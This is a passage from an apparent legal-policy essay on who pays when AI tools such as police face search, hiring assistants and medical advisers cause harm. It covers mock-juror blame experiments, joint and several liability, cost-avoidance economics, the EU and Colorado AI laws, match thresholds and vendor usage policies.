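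The user also received less blame when a developer was involved. In an earlier experiment without a developer, the user who asked only for money was given an average blame rating of 50, compared with 36 here. The AI system's rating hardly changed. If jurors think the same way, a police force has a good reason to bring the vendor into a lawsuit.

In these stories the AI system acted last, but in Hale's case people did. Carro and Lagnado tested that order in another experiment. When an AI system told a man to make money quickly and he decided to hack a bank, participants rated his blame at 94 and the system's at 26. When it told him to hack the bank, the ratings were 87 and 57. Participants blamed the man more both times, but the more specific suggestion shifted some blame to the system. A tool that returns a name also makes a fairly specific suggestion. The man in the story knew he was committing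 a crime, though, and the detective thought he was solving one, so the comparison with Hale's case is loose.

### Professionals who follow or reject AI advice

A detective may fear blame for ignoring a match as well as for trusting one. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier American experiment with mock jurors and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. They analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

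All participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected it. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

US participants rated a doctor about 0.4 of a point higher when the AI system had recommended the dose the doctor chose, for the same treatment and the same harm. A doctor who chose the standard dose received 5.45 if the system had recommended it and 5.03 if it had recommended something else. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Participants rated doctors who accepted unusual advice about the same as those who rejected it, because those who rejected it had the support of standard practice instead. German doctors also rated a colleague less favourably for rejecting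 a standard recommendation.

This suggests that a jury might be somewhat gentler with a detective who followed a match than with one who ignored it and let a thief go. That would give officers another reason to defer to the tool, besides automation bias. But the effect was small, and every group's average was above the middle of the scale. We can also learn little from the experiment about a detective who skips an obvious check, since police policies often treat a match only as a lead. No one asked participants about the AI system's developer, so the results cannot show whether the developer would receive the blame that the doctor avoided.

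### Blame assigned to something that cannot pay

An AI system has no money and cannot be a defendant, but jurors may blame it anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 US participants acted as jurors in invented accidents. In one, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. Participants divided fault among the victim, the person who used the system, the company that supplied it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

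About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. In 73% of the verdicts that did so, at least some of the AI's share later went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Many of those participants had increased everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of the verdicts the victim or the user received more blame than a proportional increase would have given them.

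One participant at first assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. When the AI system was left out of the division, the author's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. If the author lost $100,000, a rule that reduces damages by the victim's own share of blame would then leave the author with $75,000. If the company had instead taken on the system's share, the author's share would have stayed at 10% and the author would have received $90,000.

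A jury would probably struggle to find a reason to blame Hale. It could more easily shift blame from the tool to the detective who used it, which would cost Hale money if the detective did not have to pay.

These experiments are a rough guide to juries because participants read short stories alone, while real jurors hear witnesses, see documents and argue with one another. The findings are most useful as a warning to lawyers and judges that a jury's treatment of each party can depend on which other parties are in front of it.

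### Joint liability and percentage shares

Suppose Hale's losses come to $60,000, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the detective, 30% on the vendor and 10% on the developer. Under *joint and several liability*, Hale can collect the whole $60,000 from any one of them. If the vendor pays it all, it can bring a *contribution claim* to recover the others' shares. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, so Hale has to collect $36,000 from the detective, $18,000 from the vendor and $6,000 from the developer.

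Many US states combine the two and apply joint liability only to a party whose share reaches a threshold, often about half. The outcome can then depend on whether a court adds two shares together. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court held the employer responsible for both shares. The total of 64% passed Pennsylvania's 60% threshold, so the employer was jointly liable.

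If everyone can pay, Hale should receive $60,000 under either approach. The difference appears when someone can't or doesn't have to.

### When the police do not have to pay

The detective may have qualified immunity, and US judges are immune from damages for their rulings. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but federal civil rights law does not make it liable merely because it employed the detective. Hale would have to show that the city's own policy or custom, such as a failure to train detectives, caused the violation. If he cannot, he may have claims against only the vendor and the developer.

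Under joint liability, Hale could still collect all $60,000 from the vendor. Under several liability, he would receive $24,000 from the two companies and bear the other $36,000 himself.

Some states reassign the missing share to the remaining parties. Nguyen and colleagues found that these states usually divide it in proportion to those parties' fault, and that Illinois reassigns the shares of immune parties as well as insolvent ones. Under proportional reassignment, the vendor, with three times the developer's fault, would pay $45,000 and the developer $15,000. Utah reassigns immune parties' shares only if they total less than 40%, so Hale would receive just the original $24,000 there.

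A vendor that the jury found only 30% at fault can fairly object to paying for a detective's mistakes, but someone has to bear the detective's share, and Hale had no fault at all. Unlike Hale, the vendor can also charge police forces more to cover the risk, which would return some of the cost to the institutions that benefit from immunity. A careful vendor would still not be liable, because Hale must prove his case against the company even when the police are immune.

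Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Critics might worry that jurors would find a blameless rich company slightly at fault so that the victim would be paid. When the researchers explained rules like this to participants and showed them the financial consequences, few changed their verdicts enough to affect who had to pay. That is reassuring, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

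### Contracts that move the loss

The parties can also agree in advance who will pay. In an *indemnity clause*, one party promises to cover another's legal costs or damages. The vendor could require the police force to indemnify it for wrongful arrests, or a large force could demand the reverse. Hale can still sue the vendor, and the clause determines who bears the cost if he wins.

Indemnities can be sensible when one party can control a risk or insure against it more easily than the others. They are harmful when a powerful company uses them to pass on the cost of its own carelessness, because it then has less reason to be careful.

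A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. If someone brings a discrimination claim under state law over such a decision, the court must divide responsibility between the developer and the institution according to their relative fault. The law also voids contract terms that protect either of them from paying for its own discriminatory acts, although both may still buy insurance.

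Colorado's law also makes a developer liable only if the institution used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The maker of a general-purpose assistant would therefore have a strong defence against a rejected tenant's claim unless it had encouraged landlords to use the assistant for screening. The law creates no new joint liability, so a rejected tenant could still receive less than they were owed if either the landlord or the developer could not pay.

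### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed this idea, called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". The aim is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

Suppose a police force makes twenty wrongful arrests a year because of bad matches, and each arrest costs those involved $60,000 in total. The vendor could build a better tool for $200,000 a year, or the police could check matches properly for $100,000. How well the checks work depends on whether officers have enough time to do them.

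| Precaution | Yearly cost | Wrongful arrests left with careful checks | Total cost | Wrongful arrests left with hurried checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 | $1,200,000 | 20 | $1,200,000 |
| Better tool | $200,000 | 12 | $920,000 | 12 | $920,000 |
| Checking | $100,000 | 4 | **$340,000** | 14 | $940,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | 2 | $420,000 | 8 | **$780,000** |

Careful checking by officers is cheapest on its own, because adding the better tool would cost $200,000 and save only $120,000 by preventing two more wrongful arrests. This supports making the police pay for wrongful arrests. If the vendor had to pay for them instead, it would improve the tool, but the police would have no financial reason to check. The total cost would then be $920,000, which is $580,000 more than with checking alone. The vendor could offer a discount to forces that check, but it would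 need a way to verify that they did.

If officers are rushed, the cheapest choice is to combine the better tool with checking. The better tool prevents six arrests that hurried checking would miss, saving $360,000 at a cost of $200,000. Checking prevents four arrests that the better tool would still cause, saving $240,000 at a cost of $100,000. A rule that makes each party pay for failing to take a worthwhile precaution gives both a reason to act.

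The vendor therefore cannot decide how good its tool should be without knowing what its customers do. If it learns that officers never check, the better tool is worth buying, even though careful checking would have been cheaper. The same is true if the police are immune and will not pay for checks voluntarily. Making the vendor pay would then save $280,000 a year compared with changing nothing.

The answer also depends on the value placed on a wrongful arrest. Above $100,000 per arrest, taking both precautions is cheapest even when officers check carefully. Detroit paid Robert Williams a $300,000 settlement. At that value, checking alone would cost $1.3 million, and both precautions together would cost $900,000. A settlement doesn't measure a loss exactly, but this one suggests that $60,000 per arrest could easily be too low.

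Even under the cheapest arrangement in the first example, the police arrest four innocent people each year. If the police and the vendor took every precaution that was worth its cost, those four people might recover nothing under ordinary negligence law. A government could still decide to compensate them, since it jailed them for everyone else's benefit.

### Models of developers and experts

The example assumes that everyone knows how accurate the tool is. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a mathematical model in which only the developer knows how much it has invested in accuracy. In the model, an AI system advises an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may harm someone else. The expert can pay to check whether the advice is sound.

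In the model, the system is reliable with probability *ρ* and otherwise guesses at random, so its advice is correct with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone consults the system, that the risky action would cause harm. If the system says it is safe to proceed, the probability that it really is safe becomes

(1 + *ρ*)(1 − *q*) / [(1 + *ρ*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *ρ*)*q*].

The formula applies to an arrest, where the risk is that the suspect is innocent. If *ρ* is 0.8, the system is right 90% of the time. A result pointing to guilt is then right 90% of the time if half of the suspects it assesses are innocent, but only half the time if nine in ten are. A check is therefore much more valuable when police search millions of photographs than when they already have other evidence against someone.

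De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable gives the expert the right incentives to check the advice and choose carefully. It gives the developer no reason to improve accuracy, because developers in their model invest in it only when they could be held liable. Making the developer liable provides that reason, but experts may then use the system partly to shift liability. They conclude that the expert should be liable only when this is needed to make the expert check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to work without supervision.

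They also consider a compromise in which experts escape liability if they supervised the system properly. This resembles a rule that would let the police pass the loss to the vendor if the case file showed a real check. A court would need good records to apply it, and would have to distinguish a proper check from a glance at two photographs.

In the model, better technology can also lead experts to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile, and if experts get better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in avoiding them. Making the developer liable can even reduce the use of AI in the model, because experts who expect to stop checking may worry about their reputations.

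These possibilities follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real companies. A court cannot use the model to determine when face search has become accurate enough to change the rule. The model also compares putting all the liability on one side or the other, whereas courts can divide it.

An earlier model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), which De Chiara and colleagues discuss, is closer to the problem of immune police. In their model, making only a product's users liable can work if they can pay in full and everyone can see how much the manufacturer spends on safety. If users cannot pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Hale's case may meet neither condition, since the police may be immune and cannot see how thoroughly the vendor tested its tool.

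### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In the EU, people can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. That could matter a great deal for AI tools, which suppliers update often.

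Member states have to write the directive into their own laws. Less than four months before the deadline, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft legislation, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under Article 13, a court may not reduce or refuse a manufacturer's liability because someone else's act or omission also caused the damage. If a hospital acts on a defective diagnostic tool and injures a patient, the toolmaker cannot reduce what it owes the patient because the doctor was also careless. The toolmaker can still seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows. The patient must normally prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so the toolmaker can argue that the doctor would have made the same mistake without the defect.

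The directive also covers the company that supplied a defective component, which could be the developer of a model inside a vendor's product. The injured person can hold the vendor and the developer jointly liable, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

These rules are generous to injured people, but they would do little for most people in the documented cases. Article 6 allows compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. It excludes discrimination, lost liberty and pure economic loss, so a rejected borrower or tenant would have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

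If Hale lived in the EU, he could not use the directive to claim for the nine days in jail themselves. If the arrest gave him a recognised psychological illness, he could claim for the illness and for wages he lost because of it. Two people could spend the same time in jail because of the same defect, and only the one who became ill could recover anything from the vendor under these rules.

### Is liability enough?

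Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models, because courts can adapt it to very different uses. But in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways harmful. Society relies on developers to look for dangers because they know the most about their systems, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking and from publishing what they find. For example, if a vendor tests its tool on thousands of dark pictures, Hale's lawyer will use the results as evidence against it.

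Lawsuits also address only some of the harm. Even if Hale learns that police used the tool, a $60,000 loss may not justify years of litigation against a software company. An applicant whom a biased tool moves from tenth place to thirtieth has even less reason to sue.

Defenders of liability can answer that ignorance is a poor legal strategy, since negligence law judges a company by what it should have discovered, and Carro and Lagnado's participants were no more lenient toward the developer that had not tested enough. Ramakrishnan proposes going further by letting an injured person take the case to a jury without more evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety.

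The EU's directive also makes it harder to benefit from secrecy. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that its product was defective. This only partly answers Ramakrishnan, because the duty covers only evidence the company has. A developer that never ran a test has no results to hand over. It still cannot defend itself by saying that it did not know about the defect, and would have to prove that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

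Regulation has weaknesses too. A regulator can order a vendor to test its tool, but the order does not replace Hale's lost wages. Regulators' priorities also change with governments. The federal agency that had supported Derek Mobley in his lawsuit against Workday withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools, but his lawsuit continued.

Ramakrishnan proposes adding regulation to liability, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. If the law required the vendor to test its system on dark pictures and report the results, the vendor could no longer protect itself by not testing, and Hale's lawyer could ask for the results.

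## What must a developer anticipate and build in?

A law that requires a vendor to test its tool must specify which uses to test. A facial recognition manual might recommend clear, front-facing photographs, but detectives will search with dark stills because shop cameras produce so many of them. How far a vendor must prepare for such uses should depend on how much it knew, or should have known, about them.

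### Four levels of knowledge

*Intended use* is what the supplier designed and sold the system for. *Foreseeable use* also covers the ordinary conditions in which customers will use it, including ones the supplier would prefer them to avoid. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the stated purpose that the supplier should expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as haste or too much trust. *Reported misuse* is misuse that the supplier knows has already happened.

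| Level | Face-search vendor | Developer of a general-purpose assistant | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Police search a clear photograph for leads | An employer drafts a job advertisement | Test the system for this use and disclose how often it fails |
| Foreseeable use | Police search a dark, half-turned face | A recruiter asks for a summary of a CV | Test and design for these conditions too |
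| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A detective treats the top result as an identification | A recruiter rejects everyone the assistant ranks below tenth | Add precautions that are worth their cost, given the harm |
| Reported misuse | Complaints show that one force arrests people on matches alone | Complaints show that one company rejects thousands of applicants this way | Investigate, correct the problem and, if necessary, cut off the customer |

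A developer's duty is clearest for the intended use, because the developer has invited customers to rely on the system for it. Developers should take nearly as much care over other uses they can foresee. A developer that sells a system to police but tests it only on passport-quality photographs has not adequately tested it for police work.

It is harder to say what a developer must do about misuse, because the institution is also doing something wrong and nobody can list every way to misuse a general-purpose assistant. A developer should concentrate on misuse that is likely and could make someone lose their liberty, home or job. When a complaint arrives, the developer's first duty is to investigate it, since a single complaint may be mistaken.

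*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models, while users know how they will use the models but not what the limitations are. A developer that wants to anticipate misuse therefore has to ask its customers how they work.

### Why car makers must design for crashes

Courts disagreed over a similar question about cars. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a US federal appeals court held that a manufacturer did not have to design a car to protect people in a collision, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the manufacturer could foresee them. Two years later, *Larsen v. General Motors* came before another appeals court after a head-on crash drove a steering column into the driver's head. That court held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to reduce injuries from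 crashes, because crashes are a predictable result of driving. The *Larsen* rule prevailed, and the court that decided *Evans* abandoned the *Evans* rule in 1977.

Marketing can make misuse easier to foresee. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver died after a tyre failed at more than 100 miles an hour. Ford had sold the car as a high-performance model, but its tyres had been tested only up to 85 miles an hour. The court held Ford liable for failing to warn buyers, who could be expected to drive such a car fast. A vendor that advertises instant identifications should likewise expect detectives to treat its results as identifications.

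The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability adds that a warning generally does not excuse a supplier that could reasonably have designed the danger out. The preamble to the EU's new Product Liability Directive also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

US courts may not treat every AI output as a product, as the New Jersey bail-score case showed, but foreseeability matters in negligence as well as product liability. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) discusses Colossus, a program that insurers widely adopted in the late 1990s and early 2000s to value injury claims. Insurers called it advisory, but lawsuits and official investigations found that it often put heavy pressure on settlements even when an employee reviewed them. The article argues that an institution is responsible when its workloads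 and performance targets make it hard for staff to disagree with software. The argument is mainly about institutions, but a supplier that sells its tool as a way to cut staff time can foresee the same pressure on staff.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a *provider*, which develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses it. The provider is roughly the supplier, and the deployer is roughly the institution. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

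The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Article 9, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of both intended use and such misuse, but its requirement for targeted measures refers only to the risks of intended use. Other articles partly fill this gap by requiring instructions and human oversight to address foreseeable misuse.

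artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the instructions tell police not to search very dark pictures, a force that does so anyway breaches this duty, but the provider must still consider that some forces will ignore the instruction.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) dates this amendment to 27 July 2026. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems are largely exempt unless their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

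### When an employer becomes the provider

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applicants with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company does so anyway. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an institution takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. The company could therefore become a provider without realising it, which one lawyer in the article calls a "massive time bomb".

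The original developer then stops being the provider of that system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, however, it must normally help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

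Excusing a developer from helping someone who breaks its rules seems fair, but it leaves the rejected applicants with an employer that has a duty to manage the model's risks and little ability to examine the model. It also gives the developer, which could examine the model, an incentive to ban the use and keep its test results to itself.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this tactic. If a developer presents its assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the developer's examples or sales materials promoted it, for instance if the terms banned CV screening but a sales video demonstrated it.

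DLA Piper (2026) reads the law more favourably to developers, arguing that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines the term by what the *provider* intends and states in its materials. This reading is strongest when the developer has consistently excluded the use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A final version was expected by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

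Even under the draft, a developer could avoid the classification by banning hiring uses in all its materials, although its own records show thousands of recruiters ignoring the ban. The classification depends largely on what a company publishes about its product. It would protect applicants better if it also depended on what the company knows about how customers use the product.

### Colorado's narrower law

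Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have required developers and institutions to take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with the one that divides fault between developers and institutions. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the requirements the legislature dropped.

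The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer that sells a tool for important decisions to tell the institutions using it about its intended uses, known limitations, and any uses the developer knows to be harmful or inappropriate. The developer must also give instructions for human review. The law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It does not list policing, so it would not help Hale.

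The law requires little preparation for misuse. A developer must disclose misuse it knows about, but it is liable under this law only for uses it intended, promoted or agreed to, even if it has received many complaints about other uses. The law leaves other state claims intact, so an injured person could still argue that ignoring the complaints was negligent.

Colorado's law on automated decision-making technology expressly preserves an institution's liability when it uses a tool in a way the developer did not intend, provided the developer made the required disclosures. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes both developers and institutions as responsible only for intended uses, which is wrong about institutions.

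A chat assistant can be exempt from the law if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids using its answers in them. The exemption rewards a developer for adopting this prohibition but doesn't require the developer to enforce it. A developer that instead requires human review might not qualify, because it still allows people to use the answers in these decisions.

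Institutions must do more, including explaining the tool's role to the person affected within 30 days of an adverse decision. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the output. Given what experiments have found about human oversight, this standard is better than merely requiring a person somewhere in the process.

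Colorado might not enforce the law when it takes effect in January 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, so they may go unenforced until the court rules. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October.

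### Match thresholds and Amazon's advice

A match threshold is the similarity score below which a face-search tool returns no name. Suppose police search five million photographs for a thief who is not in any of them. If each innocent person's photograph has probability *p* of passing the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name is

1 − (1 − *p*)^5,000,000.

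| Chance that one innocent person's photograph passes | Wrong names expected per search | Chance of at least one wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | 5% |

A threshold that seems strict when comparing two photographs can therefore produce a wrong name in almost every search of a large database. Raising the threshold protects people like Hale, but the tool will miss more guilty people, especially in dark pictures, where even correct matches score poorly. A police force under pressure to solve crimes has a reason to lower the threshold.

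Amazon's experience with Rekognition, its face recognition service, shows that advice about thresholds can achieve little. In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition at its default threshold of 80% to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of at least 95%, and later raised its recommendation to 99%. It reported no wrong matches at 99% in its own test against more than 850,000 faces.

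In January 2019 *Gizmodo* reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which Amazon had promoted as an early police customer, did not use a threshold. Deputies received the five closest faces, however weak the resemblance. Amazon's advice may have been sound, but the product let the sheriff's office ignore it. The company could have made 99% the default for police accounts and required a supervisor to approve anything lower.

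In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely. Since Amazon was able to cut off every police force, it could also have controlled one setting.

### Declining to answer and listing candidates

A tool can also block searches of pictures that are too poor to compare. This would have protected Hale unless the detective found a way around it. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law described New York detectives whose blurred picture of a suspected beer thief produced no useful match. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched a photograph of Harrelson and arrested a man from the results. A tool can reject some substitutes, such as celebrity photographs, but an officer can still use a photograph of another lookalike.

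How a system declines to answer also affects how well people decide. Bondi and colleagues (2022) studied people classifying wildlife photographs with an AI system that sometimes deferred to them. People did better when they could see that the system had deferred but could not see its guess. The task was very different from policing, but the result suggests that a face-search tool should not show a "best guess" beside a warning that the picture is unreliable.

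Some suppliers return several candidates so that police do not focus on a single name. Hale's detective received such a list and chose the first person on it. White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of similar faces from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors in more than half of the trials involving adults, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

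The order in which software lists possible matches can mislead even experts. Dror and colleagues (2012) secretly varied where the correct print appeared in lists that software gave to 23 fingerprint examiners during their normal work. The examiners made more false identifications among prints near the top, even when the correct print was further down. Developers might reduce this effect by shuffling the list and hiding the match scores. A list also exposes more innocent people to suspicion and can suggest that the culprit must be on it.

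### Warnings and required corroboration

General warnings are easy to add but also easy to ignore. Clearview's results carried one, and CoreLogic's default message told landlords to verify records. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment still followed a biased tool to some extent after being warned. A warning specific to the output gives the reader more to act on, especially if it states what is wrong with the image and what to check.

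Even a good warning can be lost when an officer copies the name into a warrant application. The vendor could put the source picture, its quality and the warning in a single report that police can attach to the application. Fargo's detectives would also have learned from such a report that West Fargo had run its search on a photograph from a fake identity card. An officer could still leave out the report, but the omission would be easier to prove later.

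The software could also require an officer to enter independent evidence before it releases a name or exports a result. Many forces already have a rule requiring such evidence, but officers often don't follow it. *The Washington Post* (2025) examined records from 23 US police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified through face recognition without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those arrests broke the departments' own policies.

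A developer can use an on-screen text box to request a location, a fingerprint or an alibi check, and to explain that a second look at the face does not count. This will not stop an officer from typing "looks like him". The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications, though national law can exempt police. Even where the rule applies, two officers who compare the same faces would probably repeat Fargo's mistake.

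### Logs, customer checks and monitoring

A log of who searched which picture, which version of the tool they used and what it returned lets an investigator reconstruct a wrongful arrest and find others like it, though it will not prevent the first one. The supplier's design can destroy this kind of evidence. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, did not keep the AI's original draft. Without that draft, nobody could tell which sentences the officer had written. California has since required police to keep the first draft.

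Customer checks can keep a tool away from people with no proper reason to use it. Clearview's tool spread without such checks. In 2020 *BuzzFeed News* obtained records linking its users to more than 2,200 police agencies, companies and other organisations, some of which did not know that their employees had tried it. Clearview later agreed to stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' approval.

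A vendor that vets its customers still does not control who they share results with. *The Washington Post* (2024) found that officers in Austin and San Francisco, which restricted face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Fargo's detectives also used a search run by another department. A vendor can require customers to record outside requests and look for accounts that handle many of them, but it cannot stop an officer from passing on a name by telephone.

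A more serious objection is that monitoring can invade the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. A vendor that reads case files to check on detectives would learn about victims, witnesses and innocent suspects. But useful monitoring often needs much less information. The vendor can count how many very dark pictures a police force searches, how often it lowers the match threshold and how many wrong matches it reports. The developer of an AI assistant can investigate accounts that submit large batches of CVs without routinely reading everyone's conversations.

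In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report in its own business records, without looking at the customer's content. Because it acted only after journalists had exposed the practice, the case is better evidence that a supplier can withdraw a service than that its monitoring works.

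### Usage policies and practice

The large AI companies restrict in their terms how customers can use AI for many of these decisions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in employment, housing, credit and law enforcement, among other areas. They also ban real-time biometric identification for law enforcement purposes in public spaces.

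Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids using its models to make criminal justice decisions such as parole and sentencing. For hiring, housing and lending, it requires a qualified person to review the output and the customer to disclose that it uses AI. These two requirements apply when outputs reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether they protect an applicant whom a recruiter ranks privately and never contacts.

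Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services requires human oversight of decisions that could seriously affect someone's legal position, finances or job prospects. It also bars US police departments from using those services for face recognition. Clearview does sell face recognition to police, and tells them to treat its results as leads that need independent verification.

Most of these terms prohibit unreviewed decisions, but a person did look at the output in most of the documented cases, including those in Fargo and the West Midlands. Only Michigan's fraud system clearly made large numbers of decisions without review. A requirement for human review would therefore have changed little unless it also specified what the reviewer had to check.

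Suppliers can enforce stronger restrictions when they want to. *Semafor* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had refused requests from contractors working with US federal law enforcement because its policy prohibited some kinds of surveillance. A contractor usually has to ask for such an exception, but a recruiter with an ordinary subscription can paste in CVs without asking.

Critics fear that usage policies mainly protect the supplier, which can point to a broken rule after someone is harmed. The exemptions in Colorado's law and Article 25 partly support that fear. A regulator or court can give a prohibition little weight unless the supplier also designed the product to support it, looked for violations and acted on the ones it found. The Commission's draft guidelines do part of this by comparing a supplier's usage policy with its marketing, but a better test would also compare the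 policy with the supplier's complaint files.

### The Rite Aid order

None of these measures replaces the institution's own duties. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) listed such duties in a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops to spot people it suspected of having shoplifted or caused other trouble there. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees who received the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out, called the police or accused them of theft in front of their families.

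The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked either of its vendors how thoroughly they had tested their facial recognition technology for accuracy. It also alleged that the company filled its database with tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor, and did not track how often matches were wrong. One person set off alerts in dozens of shops across the country, which should have been easy to notice. False matches were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

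In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to settle with the FTC. The proposed order would ban it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and require it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used a biometric system to track customers or flag them as security risks, it would have to notify the people it enrolled and those it acted against, and answer complaints in writing. It would also have to stop using any such system whose risks it could not control. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quoted a statement in which Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called the order a "baseline".

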